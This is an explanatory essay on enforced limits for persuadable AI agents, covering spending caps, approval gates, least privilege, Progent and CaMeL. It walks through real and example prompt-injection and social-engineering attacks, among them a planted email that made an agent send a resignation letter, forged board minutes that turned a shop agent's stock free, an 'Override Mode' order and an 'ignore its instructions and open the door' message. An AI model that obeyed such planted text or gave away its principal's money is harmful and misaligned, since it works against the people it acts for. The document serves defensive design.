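# Spending caps, confirmation gates and reversibility limits as backstops for persuadable AI agents

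## Why a persuadable agent needs limits outside its own judgement

An AI agent is a language model connected to software tools that let it act, for example by paying a bill, sending an email, issuing a refund or changing a record. Its principal is the person or organisation it acts for. Because language models respond to text, an agent can be persuadable, meaning that argument, pressure, flattery or false claims can lead it to act against its principal's interests. Whoever tries to influence it in this way is a persuader. All current agents seem to be persuadable. In *SEA* (He, Han and colleagues, 2026), simulated con artists breached all 11 models tested.

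Developers can try to make an agent harder to fool. They can also assume that someone will eventually fool it, and set limits that apply regardless of what it believes, such as a spending cap or human approval before a payment is sent. A backstop is a limit of this kind, enforced by software outside the model.

### The gap between proposing and doing

A language model produces text, and other software has to act on that text before any money moves. OpenAI's *Function calling*, a guide for developers, breaks the exchange into five steps. The application sends the model a request along with a list of tools it may call. The model returns a tool call, a structured piece of text that names a tool and fills in its inputs. Code on the application's side runs the tool. The application sends the result back to the model. The model then answers in words or returns another tool call, and a long task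 repeats this loop many times.

If a customer tells a shop's support agent that a parcel never came, the model might write a call to the refund tool with an order number and an amount of $60. No money moves until the application acts on that text. In *Tools, Agents, and Workflow Automation*, a set of course notes from Aalto University, the application inspects and validates the request before executing anything. The software between the agent's proposed action and its execution is the enforcement point, where a limit can apply. Code there can look up the order, find that it cost $40, and decline the refund. The code doesn't need to read the conversation, so it isn't exposed to the customer's story.

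Many tools don't check whether a call complies with the organisation's written policy. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) points out that a tool may execute any well-formed call, even when the policy forbids the result, and reports that 78% of the failures it observed in a budget agent raised no error. Those were mistakes the agent made without anyone trying to persuade it, but a persuader can exploit the same missing check.

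### Who gets to talk to the agent

The person most obviously placed to persuade an agent is its user. *Language Model Agents Under Attack* (2025), a study of customer-service bots, includes a message in which someone claiming to be the chief medical officer orders a healthcare portal's bot into "Override Mode" and tells it to approve a patient's MRI.

Third parties can reach an agent that handles its owner's messages. In one of the scripts that He and colleagues wrote, an impostor poses as the owner's mother and says his father is in the emergency room. The impostor asks for $50 for parking and food, then $100 for a prescription, then $80 for a ride home to fetch a bag. By the end, the requests total more than $1,500 and include the login to a medical portal. Each sum is small and has a believable reason, and the researchers found that agents tended to judge each request separately, without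 tracking the running total.

One agent can also persuade another. Wall Street Journal reporters forged board papers, and a shopkeeping agent passed the contents to the AI manager above it. After some discussion between the two, the manager gave in.

Finally, an agent can be persuaded by text it reads while working. In prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in such text to make the agent do something its principal did not ask for. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attack on the company's own browser agent that an automated attacker found in testing. The attacker planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email and sent the user's chief executive a letter of resignation instead.

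### The customer-service comparison

Early injections were blunt commands hidden in web pages. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that by March 2026 the most effective real-world injections looked more like the work of a con artist. It reproduces an email that outside security researchers reported to the company in 2025. The email reads like dull office correspondence, with a friendly opening, a reference to last Thursday's meeting and some action items about a restructuring. Further down, it says that the reader's assistant tool has "full authorization" to retrieve employee profiles and should submit an employee's name and address to a "compliance validation system". In testing, the attack worked 50% of the time when a user asked ChatGPT to do deep research on the day's emails and mentioned the new employee process. That rate comes from one email and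 one wording of the request, so it is weak evidence about attacks in general. But the example shows that an injection can succeed without any of the phrases a filter would look for.

OpenAI compares the agent to a customer-service employee who can issue refunds and gift cards. Some customers will lie to get them, for example by claiming that an earlier refund never arrived, and some will make threats. The employer gives the worker rules but still expects customers to mislead the worker occasionally. Other systems, which neither the worker nor the customer can persuade, therefore limit how much any one customer can receive and flag likely phishing emails. OpenAI recommends asking what controls a human in the agent's position would have, and building those for the agent.

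The comparison makes the agent's gullibility an ordinary management problem, and I think that view is useful to someone deploying an agent today.

OpenAI expects a sufficiently intelligent model to resist social engineering better than a person would, but says relying on this is not always feasible or worth the cost.

### A shop that gave its stock away

Project Vend is the best-documented case of people talking an agent out of money. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, ran it with Andon Labs, an AI safety evaluation company. In the first phase, which Anthropic described in June 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, consisting of a fridge, some baskets and an iPad for checkout. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, could search the web, email its supplier, keep notes, change prices and chat on Slack with its customers, who were Anthropic employees.

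Customers pleaded with Claudius, the AI agent running the shop, for discounts. It issued numerous discount codes, let people use them to lower prices it had already quoted, and gave some items away, from a bag of chips to a tungsten cube. One employee asked why it offered a 25% staff discount when nearly all its customers were staff. Claudius agreed the point was excellent and announced it would end discount codes, but was offering them again within days. The shop lost money, but persuasion explains only part of the loss. The steepest drop came from metal cubes that Claudius had priced below cost without doing any research.

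The same agent refused orders for sensitive items and requests for instructions on making harmful substances, which look wrong in themselves. It is much harder to train a model to refuse harmful discounts, because a shopkeeper may properly give a discount and the harm depends on how many it gives and to whom.

In the second phase of *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic moved Claudius to Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5, and gave it better tools and instructions but no new defences against manipulation. Anthropic withheld a payment interface, so a human had to be involved in every purchase. Ordinary trading improved. During a vote to name the shop's new AI manager, an employee called Mihir proposed "Big Dawg". A colleague claimed, without evidence, that their entire part of the organisation had voted for it, and Claudius believed the claim. The colleague then suggested changing the name to "Big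 Mihir", and Claudius announced that Mihir was now chief executive. The humans running the project had to take the post back. Anthropic reports that better prompts reduced the unwise discounts, but its staff had also begun to tire of asking for them, so the reduction cannot be attributed to the prompts alone.

Anthropic then put Claudius in the Wall Street Journal's office for three weeks, which Joanna Stern recounts in *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine* (2025). The first version, on Sonnet 3.7, was strict at first and said it would not order a PlayStation 5 under any conditions. Then nearly 70 journalists joined the Slack channel. Katherine Long, an investigations reporter, spent more than 140 messages convincing Claudius that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, and it announced a two-hour giveaway of everything in stock. Rob Barry, the director of data journalism, cited an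 invented company rule and told it to stop charging for goods, and all prices fell to zero. Reporters also obtained the PlayStation (for "marketing purposes"), a live fish and several bottles of wine, and the shop ended up more than $1,000 in the red.

In that version, a human had to approve purchases, but the PlayStation still arrived. The approver was Stern, who was there to find out what the agent would do, and an approval step protects the shop only if the approver wants to protect it. Claudius also sent prices directly to the kiosk, with no price floor to keep them from falling below cost.

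The second version ran on Sonnet 4.5, could place individual orders of up to $80, and had the AI manager over it. Long returned with a forged corporate document and forged minutes of a board meeting that had supposedly suspended the manager's authority and all for-profit vending. Claudius told the manager that this looked like a fraud attempt, and the manager demanded confirmation from named people. After the two agents talked further, the manager accepted the suspension, and everything was free again. Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that the accumulated conversation had crowded out the agent's goals, and Anthropic said that this model had fewer guardrails than the ones its customers use. The testers were also unusually determined. Even so, the agents correctly identified the fraud and then went along with it, and no software control stopped them from changing the prices.

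### Resisting, detecting, bounding

Training aims to make the model refuse malicious instructions. OpenAI trains an automated attacker to find injections that work on its browser agent, then trains the agent against them. It says that most of the attacks it knows of against ChatGPT fail because the model refuses. But the model may not refuse every time, and a persuader can usually try again. If an attack works 5% of the time and attempts are independent, 20 attempts give a 64% chance of at least one success. OpenAI also says that prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully "solved".

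Some defences try to detect manipulation, often using a second program to classify incoming text as malicious or harmless. According to OpenAI, well-developed attacks usually get past such filters because spotting them amounts to spotting a lie, often without the necessary context. A detector must also be able to stop the agent's action. *Why LLM Agents Collapse Without Oversight* (2026) compared a defence that only logged its warnings with one whose warnings aborted the action. Attacks succeeded 48.3% of the time when warnings were only logged and 10.8% when they aborted the action.

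Bounding limits what an agent's beliefs can cause without changing the beliefs. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) gives an example in which a user asks for a guitar and the agent reads planted text saying that guitars must always be bought in pairs. If the policy allows only one call to the purchasing tool, the user ends up with one guitar even if the agent fully believes the text. That guitar might still be the wrong one or overpriced, because a bound doesn't control what the agent does within it. The other two defences therefore remain worth having.

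### Why a rule in the prompt is not a limit

Developers usually give an agent its rules in a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives along with the conversation. Some of these rules sound like backstops. For example, the customer-service prompts in *Language Model Agents Under Attack* tell the bot to offer goodwill "within caps". If nothing outside the model enforces the cap, it works only as long as the model follows the instruction.

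*Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (Leong, 2026) explains that the system prompt, the agent's stored memory and the output of its tools all enter the model as one sequence of text. The model weighs the developer's rule alongside whatever the persuader has written. If the rule is to refund no more than $50, the persuader may claim that a supervisor has already approved an exception, or that the limit applies per item, and the model has to decide whether to believe this. A refund tool with a $50 cap rejects any larger sum, whether or not the model believes the claim.

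The difference is easy to put as a product:

P(harmful action) = P(model proposes it) × P(software executes it, once proposed)

Training and prompt rules both act on the first factor, so a prompt rule counts as a form of resistance. Without a check at the enforcement point, the second factor is close to one. An enforced limit sets it to zero for every call that breaks the limit, provided the check works and the agent cannot bypass it. *Agentic Security* (2026) traces this reasoning to operating-system security, where a "reference monitor" checks what a program tries to do without relying on the program to behave well. On this view, a prompt changes what the model tends to output but does not filter what executes.

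Safety rules in a prompt can greatly reduce successful attacks, but their effect depends on the attack. When He and colleagues added safety instructions to GPT-5.4's prompt, the attack success rate on their Chinese tasks fell from 18.1% to 0.6%. When prompt injection was added to the scammer's persuasion, the rate with the same instructions was 45.0%. On the English tasks with injection, the instructions barely lowered the rate, from 72.5% to 70.6%. In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, Jing (2026) concluded that "a prompt is a request, not an enforcement mechanism" after an experiment in which models that were only told to seek approval let most dangerous operations through.

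### Two measures

The attack success rate is the share of manipulation attempts that end in the harmful action being carried out. The false denial rate is the share of legitimate actions that a safeguard blocks. *AgentGuardian* (2026) matches these to two older measures from access control, the false acceptance rate and the false rejection rate respectively. It separately counts legitimate tasks that fail because the model made a mistake, since no safeguard blocked those.

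The words "carried out" matter in the first definition because an attack can be scored as successful without causing a harmful action. *NOMOS* (2026) tested a gate on tool calls with AgentDojo, a standard set of injection attacks. In the workplace chat tests, AgentDojo's own scoring gave one model a 10.5% attack success rate behind the gate, but none of those attacks got a harmful call executed. Some of the scoring counts an attack as successful based on what the agent writes or attempts. The rate of executed attacks can also be too low. In the banking tests it was zero, but some injected payments still went to payees the user already knew, which that rate did not count.

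The attack success rate also doesn't measure the size of a loss. In the study by He and colleagues, an attack counts as successful if any money or sensitive information leaks, so a ¥50 loss counts as much as a ¥40,000 one. Adding prompt injection to their attacks on one small model, Qwen3-8B, raised the success rate slightly, from 84.3% to 86.2%, while the average loss per task fell from ¥3,536 to ¥891. A spending cap can likewise leave the success rate unchanged and still prevent most of the damage, so evaluating a cap requires measuring the amounts lost as well as the rate.

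The study measures false denials as well as attack success because an agent could bring attack success to zero by blocking everything. GPT-5.4, among the most resistant models in the study, also refused 45.0% of honest requests from the owner's real contacts. In *Same Operation, Different Permission*, Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested guardrails on the same operation with and without valid authorisation, and found that many of the blocks came from reviews that had failed to produce a usable decision. Attack success alone would not distinguish a guardrail that fails this way from one that correctly identifies unauthorised requests.

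## Restricting what the agent can reach

No one can persuade an agent to send an email if it has no way to send one. This is the reasoning behind least privilege, the rule that an agent should have only the tools, data and accounts its current task needs. In 1975, Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder wrote about protecting ordinary computer systems this way. In *SoK*, a survey of attacks on agents, Dehghantanha (2026) advises operators to assume that the model may follow any malicious instruction that reaches it.

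### From a task to a set of permissions

A support agent dealing with a lost parcel needs to read one customer's order and refund it. It doesn't need other customers' orders, the supplier's account or the price list. Once the operator has listed what the task needs, the next step is to issue credentials for only those things. A credential is a key or token that a service accepts as proof of permission. An agent that runs on its owner's login can open everything the owner can. The credential should also expire, and stop working after a set number of uses, so that someone who persuades the agent late in a session, or repeatedly, gains less. The enforcement point then refuses by default any call without a valid credential, because nobody can list every harmful action in advance.

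In *SAFEHARNESS*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) built software that sorts an agent's tools into five risk tiers, from read-only to destructive. When a session starts, the software issues a signed "capability token" for each tool at or below the highest tier currently allowed. By default, a token lasts 600 seconds and covers 50 uses. On each call, the software checks that the token exists, has not expired and has uses left. Each successful call uses one up.

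At the normal setting, though, all five tiers are open, so an agent that only needs to read files still gets a token for sending email. If the tokens were the only protection, a persuader could get the agent to send 50 messages in ten minutes. The tokens limit how long and how often the agent can use a tool, but they aren't restricted to the tools its task requires.

Lin and colleagues tested the tokens only as part of a larger system, which also filters incoming text, has a second model review risky calls and rolls back changes after an attack. With one DeepSeek model in a simple agent loop, the whole system cut the attack success rate from 49.2% to 26.4%, while the share of tasks that got a meaningful response barely changed. The tokens' share of the improvement is unknown. The tools were simulated, and a language model scored the results.

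### Dangerous combinations

Two permissions that are safe separately can be harmful together. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Android phones. One app can read the user's Gmail credentials but has no internet access, while another has internet access but cannot read the credentials. If the first app passes the credentials to the second, the second can send them over the internet.

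A single agent often has a combination of permissions that an outsider can exploit. To steal something through an agent, an outsider usually needs the agent to read text the outsider wrote, have access to something private, and have a way to send it out. To cause other harm, the outsider needs the agent to read the text and have a tool that acts on the world. An agent that reads emails from strangers but has no other access has little to leak.

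Ji and colleagues describe a smart-home agent that can read guests' messages and open the front door. A guest leaves a message telling the agent to ignore its instructions and open the door, and the owner later asks the agent to read the messages aloud. The researchers found this attack still quite feasible against a system using SecAlign, a training method meant to make models resist injections. If the part of the system that reads guest messages has no tool for opening the door, the owner hears an odd message and the door stays shut.

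The programmer Simon Willison proposed a general form of this separation, known as the dual-LLM pattern, in 2023. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) explains that in this pattern, a privileged model plans the work and calls the tools but never reads untrusted data directly. A quarantined model reads that data and returns values, such as a date or an amount, but cannot call any tool. An instruction hidden in an email therefore reaches only the model that has no tools.

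Isolating an agent's tools from one another can make it worse at legitimate tasks. Ji and colleagues compared their own design, SEAgent, with IsolateGPT, which puts each tool in its own compartment. They found that IsolateGPT's task success fell by as much as 34% and that it wrongly flagged up to 20% of legitimate multi-tool work. SEAgent instead labels every tool and data source and applies rules to how information moves between them. In its developers' own tests, SEAgent blocked every attack on the injection benchmarks they used and completed about as many tasks as an unprotected agent.

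### An assistant with a pile of invoices

Suppose a user asks an email assistant to summarise the invoices that arrived this month. The assistant can search the inbox and read and send messages. One invoice comes from an attacker and contains an instruction to forward every invoice to an outside address before carrying on.

If the assistant has permission to send, it may be persuaded by the line, forward the invoices and then write a good summary. The user gets what they asked for and has no reason to suspect anything. If the assistant lacks that permission, the enforcement point refuses the call even when the assistant is just as persuaded. The assistant gets an error message and goes back to the summary.

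Taking away the sending tool does not stop the attacker from influencing the summary. If the planted text says that a supplier has changed its bank details, the assistant may repeat this to the user, who then pays the wrong account.

If the user also wants the invoice sent to a colleague for approval, the agent needs a sending tool. The operator can no longer remove that tool but can limit it to the colleague's address. *SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026) uses a similar case and restricts the data as well. Its software keeps the raw invoice in a separate store and gives the agent a reference number and a short summary, such as the vendor, amount and due date. The agent can pass on the reference number but cannot open the invoice. On AgentLeak, a benchmark for leaks of private data in an agent's answers and internal messages, data leaked in 94.0% of attacked runs without a defence and in 3.2%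 with SecureClaw. The summaries can still include up to 512 characters of any one text field, which is more than enough for a persuasive sentence.

### Progent: rules over tools and arguments

An operator can write such limits by hand for one fixed job, but not for an assistant that takes any request. Ji and colleagues concede that the smallest set of actions a request needs is often unknown in advance. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write the rules for each request and ordinary code to enforce them.

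A Progent rule allows or forbids calls to a particular tool when the inputs meet certain conditions. For the invoice task, a rule might allow the email tool only when the recipient is the approver. When the agent proposes a call, the code checks that tool's "forbid" rules before its "allow" rules. If no rule matches, it blocks the call. By default, it then gives the agent the reason for the block and a reminder of the user's original task, so that the agent can continue another way.

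Access is hard to restrict in advance because a task may reveal what it needs only once the agent has started. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks the agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. The first set of rules allows the agent only to search for that email. The list turns out to include summarizing recent messages and posting the summary to the user's Slack account, so the agent needs more tools. But an attacker could use a malicious email to request more tools in the same way.

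Progent handles this by comparing the old and new rules. Write A(P) for the set of all calls that a policy P allows. A proposed policy P′ is a narrowing if it allows nothing that P did not:

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

Any other change is an expansion. An SMT solver, a program that checks logical formulas mechanically, decides which of the two it is. Narrowings take effect at once. When the agent learns that the user's Slack name is "alice", for instance, the rules tighten so that it can post to that name only. Expansions wait for approval, so between approvals the agent's permissions can only shrink:

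A(P₀) ⊇ A(P₁) ⊇ A(P₂) ⊇ …

If one of the recent messages contains an instruction to forward the inbox to an outsider, the model that writes the rules may detect the manipulation and change nothing, or it may follow the instruction and propose adding the email tool. The solver will classify that proposal as an expansion whatever the message said, and the approver can reject it.

Much therefore depends on the approver. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete rules, and that hostile text in a tool's output may lead the update step to loosen them. The solver ensures that no loosening goes unnoticed, but it cannot judge whether the change is a good idea. In tests, only 6% of updates needed approval, which keeps the number of requests low.

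### CaMeL: a plan that strangers cannot rewrite

Progent lets the agent read hostile text and then checks the actions it attempts. CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) keeps hostile text away from the planning model altogether. It builds on the dual-LLM pattern, and *CaMeLoT* (2026), an extension, explains how CaMeL works.

The privileged model sees only the user's request and writes a plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python. For the invoice task, the program might search for this month's invoices, extract the vendor and amount from each, put them in a table and email the table to the approver. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls. When the program needs information from an email's text, the quarantined model reads the email and returns a value. The planted line about forwarding invoices can make that value wrong, but it can't add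 a step to the program.

A wrong value can do harm even when the plan is unchanged. If the user had asked for the table to go to "the address in Bob's last message", an attacker who could forge that message would choose the recipient. CaMeL therefore labels every value with where it came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, a policy checks the call, its inputs and their labels, then allows or denies the call. For example, a policy might block emailing a table to anyone who isn't entitled to read the invoices it came from.

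Garby and colleagues found gaps in this tracking. CaMeL marks a variable as secret when code that depends on a secret changes it. If the code doesn't change the variable, CaMeL doesn't mark it, but the lack of change can still reveal the secret, such as whether a bank balance is above some threshold. They also found that the software retries a failed program without tracking what the failure revealed, so repeated runs could leak a secret one bit at a time. These gaps weaken CaMeL's guarantee, but they look hard to exploit, because someone would have to get CaMeL to run a program built for the purpose, and its planning model doesn't read strangers' text.

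A persuader can more simply pick among the options the plan already contains. If the plan pays invoices marked "urgent" today and queues the rest, the attacker writes "urgent". *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) calls this branch steering and does not count it as a breach, because the attacker adds no new path. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) demonstrates it on agents that operate a computer through its screen, where a fake button can lead the agent down a dangerous branch of its own plan. CaMeL also lost ability when adapted to screen use, keeping at most 57% of the performance of larger commercial models on OSWorld, a benchmark of computer tasks.

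### What the designs stop and what they cost

Most of the numbers for these designs come from AgentDojo, a 2024 benchmark that simulates a bank account, a Slack workspace, travel booking, and an office suite with email, calendar and files. The agent gets ordinary tasks, and in the attacked runs its tools return text containing planted instructions. The benchmark records how often the agent achieves the attacker's goal and how often it finishes the user's task.

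Shi and colleagues reported in 2025 that Progent cut attack success on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%, using gpt-4o, a 2024 model. The rate was 2.5% when the initial rules were never updated, and zero when a careful person reviewed every policy. They also reported that the agent completed about as many tasks as before.

The 1.0% comes from a run in which the researchers imitated a careless user by having the software approve every expansion automatically, so the solver's check stopped nothing. The rate was low because a language model mostly wrote sensible rules even after seeing the planted text, and code enforced them. This is encouraging about models as rule-writers, and attacks aimed directly at the rule-writing step raised the rate only slightly. But whether a persuader gains a permission still depends on one model's judgement, which is what a backstop should avoid. The setting that denies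 every expansion is closer to a true backstop, and it did better on security than any other fully automatic setting.

Ma and Schmid ran the benchmark again in 2026, with adapted versions of both designs alongside their own.

| Design | Attacks that succeeded, of 629 | Ordinary tasks completed, of 97 |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 31.5% | 70.1% |
| Progent (adapted) | 3.8% | 60.8% |
| CaMeL (adapted) | 0% | 29.9% |
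| SecureClaw | 0.6% | 60.8% |

Progent performed fairly well, though the agent failed nine of the 68 tasks it could do without protection. CaMeL stopped every attack, and the agent completed 29 tasks. SecureClaw's developers ran the comparison using adapted versions of the defenses, which may do worse than the originals. The unprotected agent also used gpt-4o-mini, a small model even by 2024 standards, so the completion rates are weak evidence of how a current model would do.

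A 2026 test by Garby and colleagues helps distinguish false denials from failures caused by bad plans from the model. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, turning on CaMeL's policy checks halved its completion rate, to 37.5%. The planning split was in place both times, so the checks account for the drop on those tasks.

Other designs suggest that agents can be protected while completing more of their tasks. Garby and colleagues built a banking agent whose checks are always on. It completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did with its checks off, and only two of 1,296 attacks succeeded. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) drops the split between planner and reader, tracks data through a single agent instead, and reports completion rates in the same range as CaMeL's. In its one recorded failure, which hardly counts as one, the agent booked hotel A as the user had asked, but the benchmark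 counted an attack because the agent quoted reviews that mentioned hotel B.

Such a system also takes work to set up. *Evolution Under Fire* (2026) left CaMeL out of one of its comparisons because CaMeL's interpreter and benchmark-specific policies would not carry over to the shared test set-up without replacing the core of the defence. An organisation with dozens of tools would face similar work in writing policies for them.

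### What a persuader can still do

Progent and CaMeL both treat the user's request as trustworthy. That makes sense for a personal assistant, whose user is also its principal, but it fails for a shop's support agent, whose users are customers who may try to persuade it themselves. If a customer asks for a refund, rules written from that request will allow a refund. AgentDojo tests only planted text, so its results don't show how either design would handle a customer who lies.

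Progent partly addresses this by letting an organisation write fixed rules that apply before any rules generated for the task. The generated rules cannot permit what the fixed ones forbid. Fixed rules could have stopped Claudius, the shopkeeping agent in Project Vend, from setting a price below cost, but Claudius would still have needed the power to change prices to run the shop.

The same problem arises with any permission that a task needs. A refund agent must be able to issue refunds, so a persuader can try for one that isn't due, and least privilege then has to be backed by a ceiling on the amount. A travel agent must be able to book hotels, so planted text can try to steer it from one legitimate hotel to another. Shi and colleagues say that Progent cannot stop this kind of attack, and they removed two such tasks from their AgentDojo runs. They argue that even a person could not spot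 the manipulation if the attacker controls the source of the information. They may be right, but without those tasks the 1.0% leaves out some of the cases where a persuader would do best.

Permissions also tend to widen. When a refused call interrupts someone's work, the quickest fix is to loosen the rule, which then stays loose after the task is over. Users who can set their own allow-rules may make them broad for the same reason. There seem to be no published measurements of how fast this happens with agents, but operators have a clear incentive to loosen the rules. Judging by the banking tests, an operator who turns off CaMeL's policy checks gets about twice as many tasks done, and on most days nothing bad will happen.

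Expiry dates counter this drift because somebody has to renew a permission that lapses. Software can also widen permissions by itself. When SAFEHARNESS detects an attack, it withdraws the destructive tools, and after further attacks, network access and then the ability to run programs. So that these restrictions aren't permanent, it restores one level after a number of safe actions in a row, five by default. A persuader who knew this could keep the agent on harmless work for five steps and then try again.

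## Spending caps and how they bound the loss

An agent that orders office supplies has to be able to pay for them, so someone may talk it into paying too much or paying the wrong firm. A spending cap is an enforced limit on the value the agent can transfer. If the cap is $500 a day, a con artist can get at most $500 a day, no matter how skilled or lucky they are. The operator can therefore work out the worst case in advance without guessing how persuadable the agent is.

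### Kinds of cap

| Cap | What it limits | Who can enforce it | How a persuader gets past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per transaction | Any single payment | Card issuer, payment processor, wallet, company ledger | Many small payments |
| Per period | The total in a day, week or month | Card issuer, wallet, company ledger | Waiting for the next period |
| Per payee | The total sent to one recipient | Wallet, company ledger | Adding more payees |
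| Lifetime | The total for one task, or ever | Wallet, company ledger | Starting a new task |
| Prepaid balance | The money in the account | The bank or wallet that holds it | Triggering an automatic top-up |

A card issuer receives a request for each charge and can decline it, but it sees only charges on its own card. An agent that can also pay by bank transfer has a separate allowance for those payments. A payment processor is similarly limited because it sees only the payments it handles. A wallet, the software that holds payment details and releases them, can count spending across all the cards and accounts inside it.

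The company's own ledger can cover the most kinds of loss, provided that every tool with a financial effect has to record the amount there before it acts. It can include refunds and discounts, which no card issuer would recognise as spending by the agent. But the company has to build this ledger, and the cap can fail if the ledger has a bug or the agent can edit its own limit. A prepaid balance is a cheap second limit, because it holds even if the company's software fails completely.

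### Working out the worst case

Suppose a cap of C dollars applies to each window of W hours. T is the time from the first fraudulent payment until somebody cuts off the agent's access to money, including any weekend when nobody reads the alert. A is the money available in the account, counting overdrafts and automatic top-ups, and R is what remains of any lifetime cap.

With a rolling window, the software adds up the payments from the last W hours and refuses any payment that would take the sum above C. The time T divides into T/W windows, rounded up, and each can hold at most C:

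Rolling window: worst-case loss = min(A, R, C × ⌈T/W⌉)

The brackets ⌈ ⌉ mean "round up". Many systems instead reset the counter at a fixed time, such as midnight. A stretch of T hours that starts partway through a day can touch one more calendar day than it would if it started at midnight, so the persuader gets one more allowance:

Fixed reset: worst-case loss = min(A, R, C × (⌈T/W⌉ + 1))

A $500 daily cap limits the loss from a 72-hour fraud to $1,500 if the cap applies to a rolling 24-hour window. The persuader can take $500 immediately, $500 after 24 hours and $500 after 48, and the next allowance opens just as the access ends. If the cap resets at midnight instead, the loss can reach $2,000, because a fraud that runs from 6 p.m. on Monday to 6 p.m. on Thursday touches four calendar days.

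| Time until access ends | Rolling 24-hour cap | Midnight reset | Rolling cap with $1,200 prepaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | $500 | $1,000 | $500 |
| 24 hours | $500 | $1,000 | $500 |
| 72 hours | $1,500 | $2,000 | $1,200 |
| 30 days | $15,000 | $15,500 | $1,200 |

With the midnight reset, a persuader who starts at 11:45 p.m. can collect the full daily cap twice in half an hour. The last row roughly shows the loss for someone who only checks a monthly statement, and how much a prepaid balance helps when detection is slow.

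Under a cap of $500 a day, a persuader could take the full $500 in the first minute, so an operator who already responds within the day can't reduce the worst-case loss by responding faster. A shorter window would help, but $500 spread evenly over a day is about $21 an hour, and a cap that low would block most of what an office needs to buy.

A per-transaction cap doesn't limit the total loss by itself. An agent that can make one $50 payment a minute can lose $3,000 in an hour. A per-payee cap limits the loss to the cap times the number of payees the persuader controls, and that number has no limit unless the operator fixes the list of payees. Both caps are still useful alongside a period cap. The formulas also assume that no money is recovered, which overstates the loss for some payments.

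### Two hundred agents and one story

A company may run many copies of the same agent. If 200 copies each have a $500 cap per rolling 24 hours and all act on the same false story for 72 hours, they can lose up to 200 × $1,500, or $300,000. If the caps reset at midnight instead, the maximum is $400,000, because 72 hours can span four calendar days.

Copies of one model with the same instructions have the same weaknesses, and a persuader can email all of them for free. Two hundred human clerks would be unlikely to fall for the same email in the same week, but 200 copies might. Suppose an email has a 1% chance of fooling each agent. If the agents fail independently, the company should expect two of them to fail, for a total loss of $3,000. If they all fail together, it has a 1% chance of losing $300,000. The expected loss is $3,000 in both cases, but when the agents fail together, the company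 risks a loss it may not survive.

A limit on each agent doesn't address this, so the company also needs a ceiling on the fleet's total spending. That ceiling can be much lower than 200 times the individual cap, because honest agents rarely all spend heavily on the same day. Suppose each agent spends an average of $100 a day, with a standard deviation of $80. The fleet then averages $20,000 a day, and if the agents' spending is independent, its standard deviation is $80 × √200, or about $1,130. A ceiling of $24,000 a day is about 3.5 standard deviations above the average, and it reduces the 72-hour worst case from $300,000 to $72,000. Honest spending isn't fully independent, though. Everyone reorders before the holidays, so the company would have to raise the ceiling for that week.

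The shared ceiling lets someone who only wants to disrupt the company persuade a few agents to spend the whole allowance on junk, so that none of the others can buy anything. Separate ceilings for each department would contain this, but leave the company less flexibility in dividing the total.

### Splitting payments, and spending at the same time

The simplest way around a per-transaction cap is to request smaller amounts more often. The impostor who posed as the owner's mother in the tests by He and colleagues did this, and a $200 cap on single payments would have let the first three requests through. A cap on the running total catches this, as does a human-approval threshold based on that total. If the approval threshold applies to each payment separately, a persuader who knows it will stay just below it.

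Counting the total correctly is harder when several agents spend from one budget. Sterling (2026), in *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies*, gives an example with a budget of $100,000. Agent A may spend $45,000 and agent B may spend $60,000. Both check the budget before either has paid, and each finds $100,000 available, so both payments go through and the total is $105,000. Database researchers call this write skew.

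Nobody has to persuade anyone for this to happen, but a persuader can cause it deliberately by opening many conversations at once. The possible overshoot is easy to calculate. If k agents check the same cap C at the same moment and each may spend up to m, the total can reach:

C + (k − 1) × m

The worst case comes when the shared cap has just enough left for one more payment and all the agents check it before any of their payments is recorded. With a cap of $5,000, 200 agents and a limit of $100 per payment, the total can reach $24,900, almost five times the cap.

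The remedy is to make the check and the deduction a single step, so that no second payment can happen between them. Sterling does this by sending every proposal to one "meta-agent" that has access to the whole budget and is the only component able to change it. The meta-agent applies a fixed checklist of rules, unlike the systems the paper contrasts it with, which ask a language model whether a change is acceptable and follow its recommendation. The paper includes a proof that a rule such as "spend at most $100,000" holds whatever the agents propose, even if prompt injection produced the proposal. The proof covers the design, but according to the paper, real software has bugs and a badly written rule will still run exactly as written. For a simple budget, an ordinary database that locks the balance during each payment would achieve much the same.

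### Losses that are not payments

A cap on payments doesn't limit what a shop's agent can give away through refunds, store credit, discounts and free goods. The second version of Claudius, the shop agent at the Wall Street Journal, could spend at most $80 on an order, but reporters still persuaded it to make everything free.

To cover these losses, the ledger has to give each a dollar value. A refund or credit counts at its face value. A discount counts as the normal price minus the price charged, so a $60 item given away uses $60 of the allowance even though no money has left the account. Refunds also need a limit per order, equal to what the customer paid minus any earlier refunds. Without it, a customer could collect the same $40 refund five times and stay within a $200 daily cap.

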